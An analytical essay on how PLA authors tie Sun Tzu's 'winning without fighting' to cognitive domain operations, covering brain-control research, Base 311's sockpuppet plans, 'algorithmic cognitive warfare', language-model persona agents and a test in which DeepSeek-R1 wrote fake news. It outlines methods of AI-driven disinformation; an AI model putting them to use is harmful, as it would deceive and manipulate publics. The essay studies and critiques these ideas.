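# Sun Tzu's "winning without fighting" in Chinese military writing on AI and cognitive domain operations

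## What does Sun Tzu's phrase mean, and what are cognitive domain operations?

"Winning without fighting" is the usual English shorthand for a line in the *Art of War*, the Chinese military treatise that tradition attributes to Sun Tzu (Sunzi, "Master Sun") and places around the fifth century BC. Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) are a much newer idea. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses the term for operations that try to shape how an adversary's leaders, troops and public see things and make decisions. Some Chinese military authors regard working on the enemy's mind as the modern form of Sun Tzu's ideal, and a few expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make that ideal achievable. Whether they are right depends partly on the technology and partly on what the old line and the new concept mean, which is less settled than the slogan implies.

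### The line in chapter 3

Sun Tzu's phrase comes from the third chapter, "Attack by Stratagem" (謀攻), and reads 不戰而屈人之兵, or 不战而屈人之兵 in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Stanford University's *Sūnzĭ 孫子 Bīng Fă 兵法 Art of War*, a set of teaching notes, translates it word for word as "to not fight and cause the other's troops to submit". The verb 屈 means to bend or to submit, and its object here is 兵, the troops. Lionel Giles's older translation, printed beside the original in the Chinese Text Project's *Attack by Stratagem*, reads "breaking the enemy's resistance without fighting". "Resistance" is a fair rendering, but it sounds more psychological than the Chinese, which describes an army submitting without specifying why.

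Sun Tzu first says that keeping a state whole is best and breaking it is second best, and that the same is true of an army and every smaller unit down to a squad of five. He concludes that the best of the best is to make the other side's troops submit without battle, not to win a hundred victories in a hundred battles.

Sun Tzu then ranks the targets of war. It is best to attack the enemy's plans, next best to attack his alliances, then his army in the field, and worst to attack his walled cities. He objects to sieges on practical grounds. Building the shelters and equipment takes three months, and piling up earth against the walls takes three more. An impatient general then sends his men up the walls like ants and loses a third of them without taking the city.

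Officers who trace influence operations back to Sun Tzu have some support in the text. The Stanford commentary notes that his ranking descends from ideas to physical things, from plans to walls, and reads this as a claim that war is intellectual work. Elsewhere, Sun Tzu places the decisive moment in the ancestral temple, where a count of sticks shows who will win before anyone has fought. He also defines war as the way of deceit, in which an able army should look unable and a near one far away.

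But Sun Tzu goes straight on, in the same chapter, to advise a general to surround an enemy he outnumbers ten to one, attack at five to one, offer battle at even strength, and get away when much weaker. The general who wins without fighting still takes cities and overthrows kingdoms, but with little loss.

### Did he mean it literally?

In *Cultural Realism* (first published in 1995), Alastair Iain Johnston (2020) tested whether premodern Chinese strategic thought contained a consistent "strategic culture" that influenced behaviour. He describes an outlook he calls *parabellum*, after the Latin saying "if you want peace, prepare for war". It treats the stakes with an enemy as zero-sum and violence as a highly effective way of dealing with him, but is flexible about when to use it. On this view, subduing the enemy without fighting is an idealised notion. Guo Huaruo, a PLA general who wrote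 on Sun Tzu, also thought it unrealistic, while other scholars praise it as the highest state of Chinese strategy.

One can argue, against Johnston, that the ideal was sincere. American Diplomacy's *Chinese Warfare* (1999) presents conquest without engaging the enemy as the highest ideal in any conflict. But the method it describes is to arrange overwhelming power so that an awestruck opponent gives up, and its example is the 1991 Gulf War. That war is a poor example of winning without fighting, because the coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before its ground attack.

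Two essays in The Strategy Bridge, an American military journal, question the popular reading on other grounds. *Sun Tzu's Fighting Words* accepts that Sun Tzu discouraged pitched battles but rejects the belief that he favoured non-violent competition. It attributes that belief to ambiguous translation and to readers' ignorance of the feud between the states of Wu and Yue, the only significant historical reference in the treatise. *Interpreting Sun Tzu* raises a more basic doubt about whether English readers understand his ideal at all, because they have nothing for this text like the great commentaries on Thucydides.

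The force ratios make it hard to read the line as purely peaceful. It makes better sense as an order of preference, in which the best victory is one the enemy concedes, in large part because he faces an army that could beat him. This casts some doubt on the idea that messages alone could be the modern equivalent.

Modern officers need not follow the ancient meaning. Mahnken writes in *Secrecy and stratagem* that most Chinese military leaders believe the old principles of warfighting still apply. Their planning depends on how they understand those principles.

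### "Attacking the heart"

PLA writers often treat Sun Tzu's line as equivalent to another classical expression, "attacking the heart" (攻心), which means targeting an enemy's mind and morale. That expression does not appear in chapter 3. The maxim that attacking the heart is best comes from a story set in the third century AD, hundreds of years after Sun Tzu's traditional date, in which the officer Ma Su advises the statesman Zhuge Liang before a southern campaign. Like Sun Tzu, Ma Su ranks attacking walled cities last, but he puts attacking the heart first instead of attacking plans.

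Equating attacks on plans with attacks on hearts is an old and natural step, but it is an interpretation. Plans and hearts are different targets, since a commander may be just as determined after his plan fails.

Current writing easily combines Ma Su's words with Sun Tzu's. One example is *认知域作战主要样式演进与发展趋势*, a history of cognitive domain operations by Chen, Li and colleagues (陈, 李, 2024) from the PLA Air Force's early warning academy in Wuhan. They call "attacking the heart", with stratagem at its core, the first form of such operations. In their account, mass media then produced public opinion warfare, with propaganda at its core, and social media platforms produced "algorithmic cognitive warfare". Among the winning features of the first form they list 攻心伐谋, which joins Ma Su's "attack the heart" and Sun Tzu's "attack plans" in one four-character phrase.

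### What the PLA means by the term

Landoni (2026) notes in *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* that cognitive warfare has no universally accepted definition. The best guide to the Chinese version is Naganuma (長沼, 2025), *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a Japanese study of years of articles in *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper. Naganuma finds the term "cognitive domain operations" in the newspaper from about 2015. An article from that year described the essence of these operations as seizing the initiative over the will, ideas, psychology and thinking of people, organisations and states through joint action in the physical, information and cognitive domains.

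By October 2022 another contributor, Liu Shuguang, was describing a contest of consciousness and thought that goes on in both peace and war. The method is to select, process and pass on information to influence judgement, change perceptions and win people over, and so turn the real situation to one's own advantage. Chu and Zhu (储 and 朱, 2024), in *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗*, a study of the war in Ukraine from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, are blunter about the results, which they list as social chaos in the enemy country, mistaken decisions, demoralised troops and even the overthrow of the government.

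In the *PLA Daily* writing that Naganuma surveys, the goal of cognitive domain operations is to subdue the opponent without fighting or to make victory certain with only a little fighting. People who quote this often leave out the second half, which gives these operations a supporting role in a war that still takes place.

Signed articles on the military forum page of *PLA Daily* are not doctrine. China's 2019 defence white paper discusses the coming AI-driven form of war but does not mention the cognitive domain. At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for a larger share of combat capabilities "in new domains". A *PLA Daily* contributor later wrote that the cognitive domain was one of them, but this was the contributor's own interpretation.

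### Where the concept sits

The PLA already had many names for this kind of activity. The best known is the "three warfares" (三战): public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare. The Party's Central Committee and its Central Military Commission approved them in 2003, according to Chang Ling-ling (張), a colonel in Taiwan's army. In the standard English account, *Cognitive Domain Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) places the new concept under psychological warfare, which is part of the PLA's information operations. He calls it the next generation of psychological warfare and thinks it is absorbing previously separate work, such as subliminal messaging and doctored video.

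However, the boundaries are loose. Chen and colleagues count public opinion warfare, one of the other two "warfares", as a stage of cognitive domain operations. Wu (吳, 2023), in the Taiwanese analysis *中共戰略支援部隊的認知作戰能力析議*, stresses continuity between the PLA's information warfare, the three warfares and the newer idea of cognitive domain operations. That seems the safest interpretation, since much of the content is older than the term.

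"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the form of war the PLA expects AI to bring, following "mechanized" and then "informationized" war, where networks and sensors dominate. Cognitive domain operations are something a force might do within it. The two are connected because AI could help a force produce persuasive material cheaply and gauge an audience's mood, and because the speed and accuracy of decisions matter so much in intelligentized warfare.

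### An American vocabulary with a Chinese pedigree

The technical language came from the United States. Naganuma traces it to American work on command and control in the 1990s. Much of that work concerned John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and how to disrupt the enemy's loop while protecting one's own. In 2001 the Department of Defense sent Congress a report on "network centric warfare", the idea of linking forces so that they share information. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, this report was the first to put the cognitive domain alongside the physical and information domains.

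He divides the PLA's response into three phases. In the first, from 2005, Chinese authors wrote about how commanders think and decide in wartime, and the internet hardly mattered. The second, from 2013 to 2016, was defensive. Iran's 2009 protests had first warned the PLA about social media, and it now feared that the United States would use the internet to undermine Party rule. Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming wrote of "national cognitive security" in 2013 and a year later published a book on "mind superiority" (制脑权), a goal modelled on air and sea superiority. In its 2015 *Science of Military Strategy*, the National Defense University accused unnamed countries of launching "color revolutions", popular uprisings against governments, mainly through Twitter and Facebook. Jing and Igarashi (荊 and 五十嵐) note in *中国が目指す非接触型「情報化戦争」* that the same textbook counted the psychological and cognitive domain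 as part of the battlefield.

In the third phase, PLA writing turned to using the feared weapon against enemies. Articles in Chinese military journals in 2016 and 2019 extended the concept from a general's decisions in battle to entire enemy populations in peacetime. Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged in 2019 that the capability was very likely at an early stage, partly because the terminology was so inconsistent. By 2023, PLA researchers were also writing about "social media warfare". *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) explains that this concept treats social media platforms as a space for conflict in their own right as well as a channel for propaganda.

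The starting dates are approximate. Naganuma cites an August 2003 *PLA Daily* article on the "cognitive domain" of informationized war, two years before the first phase is supposed to have begun. A book published in Shenyang in 2012, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists but could not obtain, already had "cognitive domain operations" in its title.

PLA writers sometimes borrow from American texts almost word for word. A 2005 Pentagon document listed leadership, morale, unit cohesion, level of training and experience, and situational awareness as elements of the cognitive domain. An article that Zeng co-wrote for *PLA Daily* in 2017 has nearly the same list. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that another PLA article wrongly credits a 2016 US Army manual with a focus on the cognitive domain. Its writers had apparently relied on other PLA authors.

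Chinese authors nonetheless claim an ancient Chinese origin for cognitive domain operations. Guo Yunfei, head of a PLA information engineering university, wrote in 2020 that competition in cognitive space is what ancient China called the art of attacking the heart. Naganuma thinks that PLA authors take in foreign concepts directly while also rediscovering their own classics, and that this is one reason their terms overlap and clash. He adds that China has a long tradition of attacking the heart but no scientific theory to match Russia's "reflexive control", a method of feeding an opponent information so that he freely chooses what you want.

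American writing on cognitive warfare now uses Sun Tzu's phrase too. *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement* (Giordano 2026), published by the US National Defense University, describes Pentagon work on cognitive warfare as a search for ways to "subdue the enemy without fighting".

### Whose cognition?

Searching Chinese military texts for the word "cognitive" (认知) can also mislead, because the word often refers to the minds of the PLA's own commanders.

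*理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (Zhang and Meng, 张 and 孟, 2026), a *PLA Daily* article of 24 November 2026, discusses how cognition changes in intelligentized war. It uses "cognition" to mean understanding the battlefield. In Zhang and Meng's account, this work moves from one experienced commander to a combination of people and machines, in which humans judge quality and machines handle quantity. Algorithms filter the noise from an overload of data, and commanders choose a good enough plan based on its current odds instead of searching for the best one. An algorithm might also extract the enemy's command habits from intercepted communications, but the article doesn't discuss changing the enemy's beliefs or mention foreign publics.

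Three weeks earlier, the same newspaper published Zhang Xicheng's *听清战场的“关键信号”* (张, 2026), which is about picking out the decisive signal the way a guest at a noisy party picks out his own name. Zhang uses "cognitive resources" to mean a commander's limited attention, and advises commanders to focus it on what decides the battle. Zhang welcomes AI as a filter but leaves people to judge whether an anomaly means anything.

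This sense is also the older one. Of the four kinds of cognitive superiority in the 2003 article, three concerned perception of the battlefield, knowledge and decision-making, and the fourth was psychological. So a Chinese officer who predicts that AI will bring "cognitive advantage" may mean better staff work rather than propaganda. The two senses are connected because each side in a war tries to make decisions faster than the other. *PLA Daily* contributors argued in 2019 that a side which speeds up its own decisions compresses the enemy's cognitive space, which it can do without sending the enemy any messages.

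## Which Chinese military authors use the phrase, and what do they claim?

Between 2014 and 2020, three PLA authors, Zeng Huafeng, Qi Jianguo and Guo Yunfei, tied operations against the enemy's mind directly to Sun Tzu's phrase. Zeng writes mostly about media and ideology, Qi about a joint military campaign, and Guo about brain science, so they agree less than they first appear to.

### Zeng Huafeng and the "highest state" of war

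Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote in 2019 that Zeng considers cognitive warfare the ultimate form of winning without fighting, but cites no source for that sentence. Tsuchiya's *Neuro Security* (2015), a Japanese comparison of Chinese and American ideas about war on the mind, is closer to Zeng's own words because it summarises an interview he gave with Shi Haiming, with whom he wrote the book on mind superiority. The interview was given on 27 March 2014 to the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Zeng was then dean of humanities and social sciences at the National University of Defense Technology, so he spoke as an academic rather than a commander.

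In the interview, Zeng and Shi recall that China's ancient military theorists thought the best war was one won without making the troops fight. They then say that the highest state of informationized war is to take mind superiority from the opponent without any soldiers fighting. This is a little more modest than the English paraphrase, because they are describing a goal and don't predict that most wars will reach it.

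They want this because they think ordinary war has become too expensive and too dangerous, an argument they had been making since a 2007 book. By their figures, killing one enemy soldier cost 3,000 dollars in Napoleon's time and 6 million in the 1991 Gulf War. They also argue that since 1945, nuclear weapons could destroy the winner along with the loser. Their cost figures, even if right, don't show that changing minds is cheaper than killing.

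Their American examples fit the same argument poorly, because in each one the psychological effect came from weapons that the US military had just used or was about to use. They say that during the Gulf War it held more than 70 press conferences and stunned the world with film of guided bombs hitting buildings. By their account, it frightened the Iraqis with weapons tests and exercises before invading in 2003, then fired more than 300 cruise missiles, which threw the Iraqi army into confusion and broke its will to resist.

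Zeng named four tactics for winning mind superiority in a *PLA Daily* interview of 16 June 2014. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists them, they are manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing how a country's elite thinks, and taking apart national symbols. The March interview shows what Zeng and Shi meant by each:

- Manipulating perception has six tools, which they borrow from the American futurist Alvin Toffler. Among them are accusing the enemy of atrocities, exaggerating what is at stake, demonising him and claiming to have God on one's side.
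- On historical memory, they complain about Chinese television dramas that give the heroes of the war against Japan superhuman powers.
- For the elite, the example is a group of Soviet economists who, in their telling, absorbed Western ideas, argued for a market economy in the press and led the public to give up its own system.
- Symbols include national dress, monuments and memorial days, and they approve of China's new day of remembrance for the Nanjing Massacre.

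Much of this is advice on defence, and the television dramas are a threat that Chinese producers created themselves. Zeng and Shi cite the Soviet collapse and the Ukrainian crisis of early 2014 as successful attacks, which they blame on Western manipulation. But they also say that the manipulation of Ukraine turned into armed conflict. The Soviet case fits Sun Tzu's phrase better, but it took about four decades, and an explanation that rests on a few economists leaves out the arms race, the war in Afghanistan and the state of the Soviet economy. Zeng and Shi themselves describe the contest over ideology as a long war without gun smoke, which a commander couldn't plan a campaign around.

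In October 2017 Zeng returned to the subject in *PLA Daily* with Zhu Xueling. They defined cognitive space as the area where "feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist" and where people make decisions through reasoning. In their account, the weapons are information and popular culture, the targets range from one person to the world's population, and the aims extend to changing a country's values and social system. By this definition, a film and a forged order are both weapons. Such a broad definition makes it easier to say that a state is waging this kind of war without fighting, but harder to say when anyone has submitted.

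Tsuchiya judged in 2015 that mind superiority was still only a concept. He also thinks the concept draws a good deal on *Mind Wars*, a book by the American professor Jonathan Moreno about brain science and the US military. Zeng and Shi had cited the book in 2012.

### Qi Jianguo: without fighting, but with hard strikes

Qi Jianguo is a former deputy chief of staff of the PLA, so Qi's words carry more weight than a professor's. Qi's article appeared on page 7 of *PLA Daily* on 28 April 2020, with a byline that gives no rank or post. It is about how the PLA should renew the ideas that guide its operations, and it uses Sun Tzu's phrase twice.

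Qi first uses the phrase in a passage on what militaries have fought to control in each age of war. In mechanized war, it was the sea, air and land. In informationized war, Qi writes, it will be information, cognition and intelligence, and whoever controls the opponent's cognitive domain can subdue the enemy without fighting. This is nearly true by definition, since an enemy whose perceptions and decisions you control won't fight unless you want him to. The difficulty is getting that control, and Qi offers no method at this point.

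Near the end Qi does explain. The highest state that war pursues is to subdue the enemy without fighting, "that is, to win by attacking the heart" (即攻心制胜). Qi then sets out what this requires:

| What attacking the heart requires | Qi's description |
|---|---|
| Forces | Soldiers and civilians in one joint system, using the special advantages of "people's war" |
| Means | Hard strikes and soft means as one, with the physical, information and cognitive domains all working at the same time |
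| Strategies | Study of the opponent's region and culture and of the commanders' character and psychology, so as to control them mentally and defeat them psychologically |

So hard strikes are part of how Qi proposes to win without fighting. The rest of the article is even more warlike. Qi writes that war has entered an age of "instant kill", in which an army destroys a target as soon as it finds it, and that instant attacks should bring victory in the first battle. Qi argues that the PLA should create its own openings, gather strength from several domains at the decisive moment and win quickly by lightning attack. Commanders would need lists of what to hit, with what and how hard. For Qi, destroying the enemy and preserving oneself remains the basic principle of war, and the spirit of that principle is not expected to change.

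Qi also argues that the meaning of victory is changing, away from seizing ground and killing troops and towards winning popular support and keeping society stable. If victory means that the other side's leaders and people give in, a short and violent opening blow could be a way of attacking the heart. This reading fits the text better than treating Sun Tzu's line as decoration in an article about fast precision war, because Qi includes the strikes in the explanation of the phrase. On this reading, "without fighting" has come to mean something like "without a long war of annihilation", which is much weaker than its literal meaning.

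Another article on the same page, by Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu, is about the ethics of intelligentized war, but it also gives a reason to doubt that fast, one-sided strikes would make anyone submit. Wu and Qiao argue that a side with no defence against unmanned weapons will feel greater hatred because it is helpless, whatever the casualties, and that this hatred often turns into terrorist revenge. They have weaker enemies than a modern state in mind, but they expect shock to produce rage rather than the surrender that Qi's argument depends on.

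### Guo Yunfei: from the mind to the brain

Guo Yunfei's article appeared in *PLA Daily* on 2 June 2020, and *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, republished it. The English version, Chinascope's *PLA: Cognitive Warfare Has Entered the Era of Combat for Brain Control*, names only the PLA Information Engineering University, which Guo headed.

In this translation, Guo writes that war in the cognitive domain, unlike war in the physical and information domains, "greatly reflects the idea" of subduing the enemy without fighting. Guo then traces a history from tribal chiefs, who used drums to raise their warriors' spirits and frighten the enemy, through wartime radio to AI that can fake a person's face and voice. Up to this point Guo and Zeng discuss much the same thing, but Guo then turns to the brain as an organ and describes four kinds of technology.

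"Brain reading" means recovering images or speech from brain activity, which an army could use to gather intelligence. "Brain imitation" means chips modelled on neurons, for use in robots and drones. "Brain control" uses electricity, magnetism or other outside stimuli to disrupt or steer the nervous system, so that enemy soldiers change their orders or put down their weapons. "Brain strengthening" trains one's own soldiers, for instance by showing them their brain signals in real time so that they learn to regulate those signals.

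Only brain control could make an enemy submit, because brain imitation and strengthening improve the PLA's own machines and troops, and brain reading only reveals what someone is thinking. The most advanced brain-control work Guo cites is by institutions trying to steer animals with electrodes in their brains. No military could implant electrodes in enemy soldiers without defeating them first.

Guo admits that the theory is still at an exploratory stage and that the technologies need far more research before they can be used on the battlefield. Guo also calls for ethical rules, because experiments on people can do harm, and suggests using ethics against countries that secretly develop brain control. This ethical position is hard to take seriously, because a few lines earlier Guo recommends that China work on equipment to monitor and intervene in the brain's thinking.

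The Chinese title uses the same term as Zeng and Shi's book, 制脑权. English translators write "mind superiority" for Zeng and "brain control" for Guo, and each translation suits its author. But in other Chinese texts, readers can't tell from the term alone whether it means control through television or through electrodes.

*PLA Daily* has also printed doubts about this. Naganuma cites an August 2021 article by Mao Weihao, who is cautious about brain science and thinks it will be hard to put to use soon. The only hardware Naganuma mentions is a brain-computer interface, a device that links brain signals to a machine. A PLA space engineering university developed it with a civilian university. It trains the visual perception of special forces, so it too is used on the PLA's own people.

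Landoni believes the brain has nonetheless become more central to PLA thinking. As evidence, Landoni quotes He Fuchu, who predicted in 2017 that "the human brain will become a new combat space". He Fuchu was a major general and, according to Kania's *Minds at War*, vice president of the academy that leads the PLA's military science. Landoni recalls that people in the PLA used to dismiss such ideas as a few enthusiasts recycling concepts the Americans had already dropped. More military universities and state-backed laboratories now work on them, with public money. Researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences have recorded brain activity with scanners and experimented with implants in primates.

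In Landoni's view, this broadens the meaning of winning without fighting. It used to mean defeating the enemy's will by deception, persuasion or pressure, and it now also includes targeting the biological conditions that make will and judgement possible. He adds that the boldest claims may not be technically achievable, and that interest in a capability is not evidence of having it.

But it is doubtful whether an attack on the biology of a soldier's brain would count as "without fighting". Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes a 2018 article in which researchers at Zeng's university proposed using light waves, electromagnetic waves and microwaves to cause psychological damage, confusion and hallucinations. They call this "cognitive interference" and include lethal means in it.

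Here too, the link to Sun Tzu is mostly Landoni's. The sentence he quotes from He Fuchu doesn't contain the phrase "winning without fighting". Other outside readers have also added it. When Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation of Beauchamp-Mustafaga's article in January 2020, the headnote described winning without fighting as the final goal of all PLA manipulation of social media, though Beauchamp-Mustafaga had used the phrase only about Zeng.

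### Without fighting, or with little fighting?

Three authors are too few to represent the PLA, but Naganuma surveyed more widely. He worked mainly from articles by officers and specialists published in *PLA Daily* and other leading Chinese newspapers since July 2019, when the defence white paper came out. He sorted what they say about cognitive domain operations by means, expected results, actors, targets and end state, and compared it with Western research on cognitive warfare. He doesn't say how many articles he used, so his results show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

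On 4 August 2022, *PLA Daily* (2022) published an essay on "fan wars" in its series on cognitive domain operations. Fan wars are clashes between online communities, each devoted to a particular person or thing. The author expects them to play a pivotal part in future wars.

Naganuma reports two goals, submission without fighting and certain victory with only a little, and cites a single article for both, published by Wu Jiaxi on 7 June 2022. Wu shares a name with the co-author of the ethics article printed beside Qi's. Naganuma therefore treats one contributor's formula as typical. Qi's article supports this reading, since Qi had already combined the ideal of not fighting with a plan for quick victory two years earlier.

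The two goals place very different demands on a military. Submission without fighting requires the enemy to give way before any battle, so the operation has failed once a battle starts. Victory with little fighting still involves a war, which work on the enemy's mind makes shorter. Most of the military results that Naganuma collects belong to such a war. Enemy troops lose the will to resist or, for a time, the ability to fight, and their commanders make wrong decisions. These results are most useful to a force ready to exploit them. Other results, such as splitting public opinion or turning people against their government, could come in peacetime and might in principle lead to submission on their own.

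Naganuma thinks that Western researchers have overlooked how much PLA authors stress the contribution of cognitive operations to military victory. This seems right, and it makes the Chinese position more sensible than the slogan "winning without fighting", but also harder to test. If the PLA won a short war after heavy bombardment and propaganda, nobody could easily say how much the propaganda had contributed.

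The phrase also has a third meaning. Jing and Igarashi put "winning without fighting" in the subtitle of their study of Chinese "non-contact" war, in which a force achieves its goals across the physical, cyber and cognitive domains without coming into contact with the enemy. A long-range missile strike is also non-contact for the side that launches it.

### America first, China responding

PLA authors usually present the United States and its allies as having started this kind of conflict. Zeng and Shi take almost every example of a successful attack from the West. They list American dominance of the internet and of popular culture among China's weaknesses, and they count academic exchanges and scholarships as channels for Western values. Tsuchiya says that writers on mind superiority characteristically blame all of China's own problems on the West. He also cites a *PLA Daily* article of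 April 2014 which warned that messaging apps such as WeChat would be used to persuade Chinese soldiers that the army should serve the state instead of the Party.

Chu and Zhu, also from Zeng's university, apply the argument to the war in Ukraine. They write that Western countries used their control of platforms and media to put Russia under constant cognitive pressure, which undermined the legitimacy of its campaign, lowered public support for the war and limited its leaders' options. They conclude that China must build up both attack and defence to counter American designs. But they also describe the Western effort as closely tied to support for Ukraine's operations on the ground, and Russia had been fighting for two years when they wrote in 2024, so their example is evidence at most that cognitive pressure can play a supporting role in a war.

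Some of this defensive language is surely sincere, since the Party does fear subversion. It is also convenient, because an author who attributes a method to the Americans can recommend it as self-protection. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023), in *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, finds that PLA researchers frame much of their work as a response to US military programmes. He can't tell how much of the work is new, or whether the most ambitious authors are mainstream or outliers competing for resources. The second possibility deserves some weight. Landoni names the National University of Defense Technology (Zeng's university) and the PLA Information Engineering University as places doing research on reading and using brain signals. Guo was president of the Information Engineering University when *PLA Daily* printed the call for more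 of that research.

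## What is AI supposed to do, and what has been done with it?

Chinese authors who write about using AI on an enemy's mind mostly mean software that studies people and sends them messages, rather than the brain technologies that interested Guo Yunfei. As in an advertising agency, the work is to profile an audience, write posts or imitate a voice, choose when to publish, measure the response and adjust. People did all this long before AI, but the authors expect machines to reach far more people at once with fewer staff.

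In 2023, researchers at the PLA Air Force Early Warning Academy described a version of this cycle that they called "algorithmic cognitive warfare". Krypt3ia (2026), a security blog, summarises its six stages in *China's cognitive war machine*. The operator profiles an audience, captures its attention, shapes how it interprets what it sees, encourages the desired reaction, intervenes if necessary and monitors the result. The material can be true, for example when an operator amplifies a real grievance.

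The cycle depends on data and access. SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), an American analysis, distinguishes the algorithms that track and analyse individuals from the recommendation algorithms that decide what people see on social media. A military can build the tracking algorithms itself, but the recommendation algorithms belong to whoever runs the platform, and many of the platforms popular in Taiwan and the United States are American.

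### Base 311 and the sockpuppets

The PLA's main psychological warfare unit, Base 311, had trouble with those platforms. In October 2018 four of its researchers, Liu Huiyan, Xiong Wu, Wu Xianliang and Mei Shunliang, published an article on equipment for cognitive domain operations in the journal *National Defense Technology*. They named Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE, and admitted the PLA had done "little research" on the technology for operating on mainstream social networks.

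According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, the engineers said China needed to improve its big data, deep learning and natural language processing (software that handles human language). The uses would include synthetic voices, online propaganda, subliminal messages and analysis of internet users' feelings. They also raised the possibility of buying or renting civilian equipment to cut costs, provided the PLA could keep it secret. Their admission is better evidence than a prediction about future war, though engineers who want new equipment have a reason to exaggerate what they lack.

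The four wrote the article in May 2018, and it was published a month before Taiwan's local elections, in which Taiwan's government says China interfered. Anonymous Taiwanese security officials blamed the Strategic Support Force, the PLA branch that then included Base 311. Other researchers suspected Party departments or private contractors. Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga think cognitive domain operations are the concept behind Chinese interference in Taiwan. The concept was evidently in use before Base 311 had the AI it was asking for.

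Some items on the list were already old. In December 2011 PLA researchers had proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to trick an enemy into wrong decisions. They distinguished distorted videos, wholly fake ones and "videos for deterrence". Tricking an enemy with a forged order is a much narrower task than persuading a population, because the order only has to fool a few people for a short time.

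Language was another obstacle. In 2017 a graduate student at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute wrote about how to address Taiwanese users of PTT, a popular bulletin board, without sounding like a mainlander, and warned that these users spot mainland phrasing very easily. Naganuma points out that generative AI could remove this barrier.

In June 2019 Base 311 staff co-wrote an article with a more radical proposal, that the PLA replace sockpuppets (马甲), the false online identities that people run by hand, with software for "intelligent public opinion guidance". The software would generate and adapt content by itself and choose the best time and method for coordinated posts. It would presumably still need accounts to post from, but fewer people to run them. Language models good enough to make this plausible became widely available only in late 2022.

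### Machines for leaders, fans for the public

Pang Hongliang, a Chinese writer on future war, imagined a scenario in which tiny machines intimidate an enemy's leaders while bots prepare the public. Only the bots are used for persuasion. A leader who gives way to the machines yields to a physical threat, so the scenario is closer to Qi Jianguo's hard strikes than to propaganda.

Xue Yanxing's August 2022 PLA Daily essay on "fan wars" instead describes a method that relies on crowds. In Xue's account, software profiles people by identity, interests and location, and groups those who think and feel alike. Someone then produces information that carries a point of view, and an algorithm delivers it to the right groups. The fans adopt the view, pass it on and work each other up until the group's emotion explodes. Xue likens clicks, likes and shares to bullets. Crude footage that ordinary civilians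 film of what they see may be the most effective material, because it seems authentic and spreads fast.

Xue, writing a few months before ChatGPT came out, gives AI a modest role. It sorts and delivers content that people produce, and the anger also comes from people.

Xue claims that winning over public opinion may bring greater strategic gains than destroying targets or seizing ground. But Xue also includes attacks on the enemy's electricity, networks, servers and phones among the basic forms of fan war. These attacks are supposed to silence the other side, and they would also cut off much of the audience for targeted messages. An attacker would have to choose between persuading a city's residents and cutting off their power and communications, unless the audience that mattered was elsewhere.

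### "Algorithm plus stratagem"

None of these proposals depends on Sun Tzu, but Chen and colleagues explicitly connect him to AI in a history of cognitive domain operations that begins with attacking the heart and ends with algorithms. They describe "algorithm + stratagem" as the core support of the newest form, "algorithm + content" as its key factor and "algorithm + platform" as another important support.

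They also use their word for stratagem (谋略) to describe the core of the ancient form. So in their scheme a person still has to decide whom to deceive and to what end, and the algorithm finds and reaches those people. This division of labour is sensible, but it undercuts the idea that AI makes Sun Tzu's ideal newly achievable, because if the stratagem is poor, the algorithm will just deliver it to more people.

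Chen and colleagues also expect cognitive domain operations to become fully integrated into hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with other means, and to blur the line between peace and war.

### Language models as people

According to Krypt3ia, a May 2026 publication from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control predicts that cognitive warfare will move towards "large-model cognitive agents". These are programs built on language models that could maintain an artificial identity, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with one another. They would be much closer to what Base 311 staff wanted in 2019 than conventional bots that post from a script are.

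A second use is rehearsal. If language models can imitate the members of a society, a planner could test a message on the simulation first. Krypt3ia attributes papers from February 2026 on such simulations to researchers associated with the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its National Defense University. Two 2026 papers in the *Journal of System Simulation* show the state of the general research. In *Social Cognition Simulation with Large Language Model-driven Agents*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each simulated person attributes, a memory and the ability to plan and act, and they list military science among the applications. In *LLM-driven Multi-agent Social Network Simulation*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) review work on individual behaviour, interaction and network-wide effects such as group polarisation.

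Zhang and colleagues list matching the simulation to reality as a challenge, and Li and colleagues say much the same about checking whether the agents behave like people. This problem makes the simulations nearly useless to a military planner, because the reactions hardest to predict are those of a foreign public under threat of war, and there is very little data from such moments to check a model against.

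### A civilian objection

In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), a study of generative AI and international security, civilian scholars Jia Zifang (China Foreign Affairs University) and Wang Dong (Peking University) accept that generative AI strengthens cognitive warfare but expect it to lead to more fighting.

Jia and Wang argue that, until recently, people had to make the material. A professional text or video took hours or days, and nobody could predict whether it would work or measure afterwards whether it had. They compare this to arming a starship with a twelve-pounder cannon from Napoleon's time. With generative AI, an attacker could release thousands of versions of a false claim. Most would soon stop circulating, but a few would suit people of a particular nationality, class or education and keep spreading, as useful mutations do in biology. The attacker wouldn't need to know what persuades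 people, because the audience would select the versions that spread.

This is cleverer than the usual claim that more propaganda works better. But the selection favours whatever people pass on, and a rumour can spread because it is funny or outrageous without changing what anyone would do in a war.

Jia and Wang's second mechanism is lasting "information pollution", in which false and worthless material crowds out the rest. On 10 February 2025 they tested part of this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. It wrote ten short news items about a discovery of alien life, with invented data, institutions and interviews, then a press article summarising them. The model also labelled the items as fiction, which Jia and Wang attribute to their promise in the prompt not to publish them. The test confirms that fake news now takes little effort to write. It had no readers, so it didn't measure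 whether anyone would have believed the items.

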